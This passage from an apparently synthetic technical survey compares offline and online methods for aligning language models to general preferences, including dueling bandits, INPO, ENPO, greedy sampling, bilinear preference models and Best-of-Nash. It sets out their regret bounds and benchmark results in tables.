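Large coefficients also occur outside games. Kim and colleagues cite earlier proofs that, even with Bradley–Terry preferences, finding the best policy can take a number of samples that grows exponentially with 1/β. With scores, however, a developer can settle for a good policy that the data cover well, whereas in the game the data must also cover the strongest opponents.

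The table compares guarantees for offline learning, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. C stands for the coefficient each result uses.

| Result | Target | Coverage | Error | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and Du, one step | Ordinary equilibrium | Equilibrium policy against every opponent | √(C · S · k²/n) | Count pairs and solve small games |
| Iterative χPO | Ordinary equilibrium | A near-best reply to the trained policy | C/√n, plus the shortfall | Regression in up to about n rounds |
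| Ye and colleagues | Regularised equilibrium | Equilibrium policy against every opponent, measured by model disagreement | √(C/n) | Search over all plausible preference models |
| Zhang and colleagues | Regularised equilibrium | Equilibrium policy against every opponent | (1/β + 1/β³) · C/n | Exact equilibrium, or self-play with an extra 1/(β√T) |
| Wu and colleagues | Regularised equilibrium | Reference policy against itself | About e^(8/β) · C/(β³n) for small β | Exact equilibrium of one fitted model |
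| Chen and Zhang, m players | Regularised Nash equilibrium | Reference policy against every departure by one player | m · e^(m/β) · C/(βn) | Exact equilibrium, often intractable |

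## Can new comparisons or extra sampling get around the limit?

In the four-response game, no fixed dataset from the reference policy is enough, because it never contains *d*, the response that could beat the developer's policy. A developer who can ask for new comparisons can look for such responses during training. The number of comparisons needed depends on the method for selecting them. Without collecting new comparisons, a developer can also draw many responses from a finished model and use a fixed preference model to select among them, but this adds no information about what people prefer.

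### Learning from duels

In a dueling bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks two responses, shows them to a judge, and sees only which one wins. It learns about a response only by trying it. The multiplicative weights rule from self-play uses every response's win rate, but it can be adapted to learn from one comparison at a time. The learner draws a response y and an opponent independently from its current policy π_t. If y wins, the policy stays the same. If y loses, the learner multiplies π_t(y) by e^(−s/π_t(y)) and rescales. Dividing by π_t(y) makes up for how rarely the learner tries y, so the average exponent for each response is −s times its loss rate, as in the exact update.

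Noise in the verdicts raises the regret. If the learner starts with equal probability on each of k responses and uses step size s over T comparisons, its expected regret against any fixed opponent is at most log(k)/s + skT/2. With the best step size, this bound is √(2kT log k). Averaged over runs, no opponent then beats the mixture of the learner's policies more than 1/2 + √(2k log(k)/T) of the time. In the four-response game, about 110,000 comparisons lower this limit to 51%, whichever game is the real one. With data from the reference policy alone, no method can guarantee a limit below 62.5%.

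Dudík and colleagues extended dueling bandits to problems with context, such as a user's prompt, where the learner chooses among policies. With N candidate policies, the same calculation gives regret of √(2kT log N). Regret grows slowly with the number of policies because N is inside the logarithm. It grows faster with k, the number of possible responses, and a language model has far too many responses to try each one.

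Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, treat the judge's verdict as the reward in a two-player game, so algorithms that learn equilibria from ordinary rewards can also learn from comparisons, including in tasks with several steps. The rule above is a one-step example and needs 2k log(k)/ε² comparisons to keep every opponent's win rate at or below 1/2 + ε. If responses had Bradley–Terry scores, the learner could compare each one with a fixed baseline and calculate the scores from the win rates. In a general game, a win rate against the baseline may reveal nothing about results against other opponents, so the opponent has to change as the policy does.

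### Choosing an informative opponent

Most theory for language models concerns the regularised game and uses a preference model to generalise from one response to another. An early online method of this kind, by Ye and colleagues, fits a preference model to the comparisons collected so far. It then draws one response from the equilibrium policy of the learned game and the other from a second policy, chosen to make the outcome of the comparison as uncertain as possible.

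This method's regret grows as √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks as 1/√T. But the method needs a solver for the regularised game and a way to search for the most uncertain opponent. In their work on greedy sampling, Wu and colleagues found that search too hard to implement even in a small simulation, so they replaced it with a tournament among several sampled responses.

### Sampling only from the current policy

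Self-play methods such as INPO avoid these computations by drawing both responses from the current policy. They collect new comparisons, but only between responses the model already tends to write. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this sampling method can require exponentially many comparisons as the KL penalty weakens.

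The example has one prompt and three responses. Judges always prefer *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, and are evenly split between *a* and *c*. The reference policy gives *a* and *c* with probability e^(−1/(4β)) each, and otherwise gives *b*. As long as INPO's samples contain only *b*, every comparison is between *b* and itself. All policies then fit the data equally well, so training may leave the reference policy unchanged.

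With β = 0.01, the probability of *a* is about one in 72 billion. After 180 million comparisons, there is at least a 99% chance that INPO has sampled only *b*. An opponent that always answers *a* would beat the reference policy almost every time. Its KL penalty would be 0.25, so its payoff would be about 0.75, compared with 0.5 for a tie. A smaller β makes the search harder because even rarer responses become worth finding.

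### Adding an explorer

Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), from Nan and colleagues, adds a policy used only to choose informative responses. Each round t has three steps.

1. Collect t pairs, each with one response from an earlier policy and one from the explorer. Then estimate how often every response collected so far beats the current policy, using t sampled opponents for each.
2. Fit the next policy to the self-play update by least squares. An extra term rewards the new policy for giving probability to responses recently drawn from the current one, which keeps the two policies close.
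3. Choose a new explorer that gives responses on which the data leave the new policy most uncertain.

To measure that uncertainty, let π be any other candidate policy and let g(y) = log[π_t(y)/π(y)], where π_t is the new policy. The explorer is the policy π̃ for which some π makes the following ratio largest:

(E[g(y)] − E[g(y')])² / (λ + S(π)).

Here y comes from the policy before the update, y' comes from π̃, and λ is a positive constant. S(π) adds up, over all rounds, the average squared difference in g between the two responses in a pair. The ratio is large when π and π_t differ on the explorer's responses but match on the pairs already collected. In the three-response example, S(π) is zero for every π if the data contain only *b*. A policy that often answers *a* can then score highly, and comparing its responses with *b* shows that *a* wins.

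The theorem assumes that the set of candidate policies is finite and, except very near the equilibrium, contains the exact result of each update. It also assumes that the probabilities any two candidates give to the same response differ by at most a factor of e^(V/β), where V is a constant. Regret then grows as √T, apart from logarithmic factors. For a fixed V, the factor multiplying √T grows roughly as 1/β² instead of exponentially. The method doesn't need a preference model or an equilibrium solver, but finding the explorer is a hard search.

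The bound also depends on coverage, but unlike in the offline results, the learner has to create that coverage itself. The bound's coefficient is small if some distribution over pairs would cover every pair of candidate policies, whether or not the reference policy generates such pairs. The coefficient is at most k² with k possible responses, and at most N² with N candidate policies.

ENPO replaces the exponential data requirement with a very large polynomial one. Round t requires about t³ comparisons, so 100 rounds take about 26 million. Halving the guaranteed shortfall takes four times as many rounds and about 256 times as many comparisons. The constants are also large. With β = 0.1, V = 1, a 5% chance of failure and the smallest possible coverage term, the theorem guarantees an average shortfall of 0.1 only after about 8 × 10¹⁴ rounds. Nan and colleagues say they did not try to minimise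 the number of comparisons per round.

### Testing a simpler explorer

In their experiments, Nan and colleagues used a lighter version called DENPO, which replaces the search for an explorer with an approximation. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three iterations on 20,000 prompts each, and compared DENPO with INPO and with XPO, which adds exploration to DPO. The table gives averages over three runs, with GPT-4 Turbo as the AlpacaEval judge.

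| Method | Step size | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 28.6% | 36.4% |
| XPO | – | 40.8% | 45.3% |
| INPO | Default | 45.8% | 50.8% |
| INPO | Eight times larger | 26.8% | 17.7% |
| DENPO | Default | 44.3% | 50.7% |
| DENPO | Eight times larger | 47.9% | 55.1% |

At the default step size, DENPO does no better than INPO. Its advantage appears with larger steps, where INPO falls below the starting model. The best DENPO setting leads the best INPO setting by 2.1 points on AlpacaEval and 4.3 on Arena-Hard. This advantage might come from the term that keeps successive policies close, since that term should also help with large steps. These scores don't separate the term's effect from that of exploration.

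A reward model labelled the comparisons, so the training preferences contained no cycles. At the default β of 0.0025, the hard example would require on the order of e^100 comparisons. INPO still improved by 17 points in three iterations, which suggests that useful responses to ordinary prompts are much easier to find than *a* is in that example.

### When greedy sampling is enough

Wu and colleagues show that a learner does not need an explorer if the penalty is strong enough. Their online method draws one response from the regularised equilibrium of the fitted preference model and the other from the reference policy, then refits the model and repeats. They call this greedy sampling because the learner acts on its best estimate without accounting for uncertainty.

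The regret is of order e^(1/β) · E · log(NT/δ), where N is the number of candidate preference models and δ is the accepted chance of failure. E is the eluder dimension, which measures how long new comparisons can keep revealing disagreements between models that agreed on the earlier ones. The theorem assumes that one of the candidate models is correct.

As in the offline results, the loss in the regularised game is proportional to the square of the preference model's error. This squared error is roughly proportional to 1/t after t comparisons, so the losses over T rounds add up to about log T. For a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and log T is about 14. But the factor e^(1/β) can outweigh this gain, and it leaves out some of the dependence on β. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, calculate a factor of e^(9/β)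 when they apply the result to their own preference model.

Wu and colleagues' simulation compares greedy sampling with methods that explore more, using six possible responses and β = 1. The regret curves are similar, with greedy sampling slightly worse. The penalty is so strong at this β that the exponential factor can have little effect.

Lee and colleagues remove that factor by assuming more about both the preferences and the learner. They describe each response by d known features, φ(y), and set

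P(y ≻ y') = σ(φ(y)ᵀ Θ φ(y')),

where Θ is an unknown table of d × d numbers that changes sign when its rows and columns swap places. This has the same form as the General Preference Model, which can represent cycles, except that the features are fixed in advance. Θ has d(d − 1)/2 free numbers. With ten features the learner has to estimate 45 numbers, however many responses there are.

They also assume that the learner already has an exploration policy whose responses vary in every direction of the feature space. A constant C_min measures the variation in the weakest direction, and can't exceed 1/d. The learner draws one response from its current equilibrium policy and the other from this exploration policy. Apart from constants that depend on the curve σ, regret is at most of order

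(1/β) · d⁴ · (log T)² / C_min or d² · √(T/C_min) · log T,

whichever is smaller. The second bound doesn't contain β, so the guarantee survives when the penalty becomes very weak or disappears. The result also holds for other penalties that curve strongly enough, so a logarithmic rate does not require KL.

When T is small compared with d, Lee and colleagues propose exploring for a fixed number of rounds and then keeping one policy for the remaining rounds. If Θ has rank at most 2r, regret is of order √(rT/β)/C_min², again up to constants and logarithms. For well-spread features, where C_min is about 1/d, this scales with d as d², compared with d^2.5 in the greedy method's √T bound.

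These theorems depend heavily on the exploration policy. If the four responses in the earlier game had unrelated features, the policy would have to produce *d* regularly. Lee and colleagues suggest that developers can get varied responses by using several models or by making the sampling more random. This plausibly produces ordinary variation, but it doesn't guarantee that the samples will include an unusual response that beats the current policy.

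Nan and colleagues also give BENPO, a version of ENPO that combines logarithmic regret with active exploration. For each prompt, it searches the possible responses for the most uncertain comparison. It avoids the exponential factor without being given an exploration policy, but it again needs a preference model and an equilibrium solver. No known method achieves logarithmic regret without such a solver.

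The table leaves out constants and most logarithmic factors.

| Method | Upper bound on regret over T rounds | How it explores |
|---|---|---|
| Dueling bandit with multiplicative weights | √(kT log k) | Tries individual responses |
| Ye and colleagues | √T | Seeks the most uncertain opponent |
| ENPO | √T/β², with about t³ comparisons in round t | Trains an explorer |
| Greedy sampling | e^(1/β) · E · log T | Uses the reference policy |
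| Bilinear preferences, greedy | d⁴(log T)²/(β · C_min) or d²√(T/C_min) | Uses a given exploration policy |
| BENPO | E · log T/β | Searches for the most uncertain response |

The dueling bandit result and the second bound for bilinear preferences apply to the ordinary equilibrium. The other four methods restrict policies to responses that the reference policy can give, so they can't find *d* if the reference policy never gives it. If the reference policy gives *d* once in a million responses, exploration can make *d* common in the data.

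### Drawing more responses at answer time

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and change how its responses are selected. Best-of-Nash, from Hosseini and colleagues, samples N responses to a prompt and uses a fixed preference model to compare every pair. It then computes the equilibrium of the game restricted to those responses, which is a probability distribution over them, and samples its answer from that distribution.

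Nash Mirror Descent replaces the exact equilibrium calculation with repeated self-play updates on the same N responses and returns the average policy. Both methods use N(N − 1)/2 comparisons from the preference model, but the updates are faster than an exact solution when N is large.

The guarantees depend on the preference model's root-mean-square error on pairs drawn from the reference policy, ε, and on universal coverage, C. Universal coverage is the largest coverage coefficient of any policy, which equals one over the probability of the rarest response. If N is at least 4C · log(2/ε), the duality gap on the probability scale is at most 3εC for Best-of-Nash and 5εC for Nash Mirror Descent. The game with one uncertain pair gives a lower bound of εC/(2√2), so no method using the same preference model can improve on these guarantees by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

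Suppose that ε = 0.02 and C = 5. The model can then have at most five possible responses to the prompt, each with a probability of at least 20%. For Best-of-Nash, the theorem requires 93 samples and 4,278 pairwise comparisons, and guarantees a gap of at most 0.3. An opponent could therefore win up to 65% of the time. Nash Mirror Descent needs 96 updates, and its gap is at most 0.5.

More samples would hardly help. The chance of missing a particular response in 93 draws is already about one in a billion. Hosseini and colleagues' bound for Best-of-Nash is 0.202 before they round it up, of which 0.2 comes from errors in the preference model and only 0.002 from sampling.

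If C = 20 and ε stays the same, the bound for Best-of-Nash is 1.2. The gap can't exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. A sharper bound comes from the fact that an average error of ε limits the error on any single pair to εC/√2, or 28 percentage points here, so once the samples include every response, an opponent can win at most 78% of the time. For written text, even this bound gives no useful guarantee, because some responses are so rare that C is enormous.

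### Experiments with Best-of-Nash

Hosseini and colleagues tested both methods with 64 samples per prompt from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash compared the chosen responses with reference answers on 100 prompts from each of three datasets. The table gives win rates, with draws counted as half a win. The last column shows results for a method that uses the same preference model but picks the response with the highest average win rate against the other samples.

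| Dataset | One sample | Best-of-Nash | Nash Mirror Descent | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9% | 73.5% | 73.1% | 72.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | 44.1% | 68.8% | 67.8% | 67.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 23.9% | 48.8% | 46.7% | 45.7% |

Most of the gain comes from choosing among many samples, since the equilibrium adds only 0.9 to 3.1 points over picking the response with the highest average. This is partly because the response with the highest average also beat every other response in 73.8% of the sets of 64 responses that Hosseini and colleagues examined, according to the preference model's predictions. In those sets, the equilibrium always picks the same response. This is evidence that single winners are common among a model's responses to a prompt, at least according to one AI judge.

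Another test used a Bradley–Terry reward model and a pairwise preference model trained from the same starting model and data. With 128 samples, Best-of-Nash won 68% of comparisons and choosing the highest reward won 64%, a difference that could be due to chance in a test of about this size. On a much smaller model, Nash-MD training raised the win rate from 34.2% to 41.5%, while Best-of-Nash without training reached 50.5%. But Best-of-Nash needs 64 responses and 2,016 comparisons for each answer, whereas a trained model needs one response.

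These figures again measure success only against fixed reference answers. Hosseini and colleagues also note that neither method can recover good responses that the model almost never writes.

### New labels can correct the preference model

In the running example, people prefer C to A 70% of the time, but a preference model that predicted the opposite led self-play to always answer A. Best-of-Nash makes the same mistake whenever A is among its samples, so drawing more samples makes the mistake more likely. If people compared A with C 50 times, A would have less than a 1% chance of winning half or more, and the developer could correct the error.

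The learner still has to compare the right pair. If it drew both responses from a policy that always answers A, it would only compare A with itself. Drawing the second response from a reference policy that chooses each of the three responses equally often would make about a third of the comparisons between A and C.
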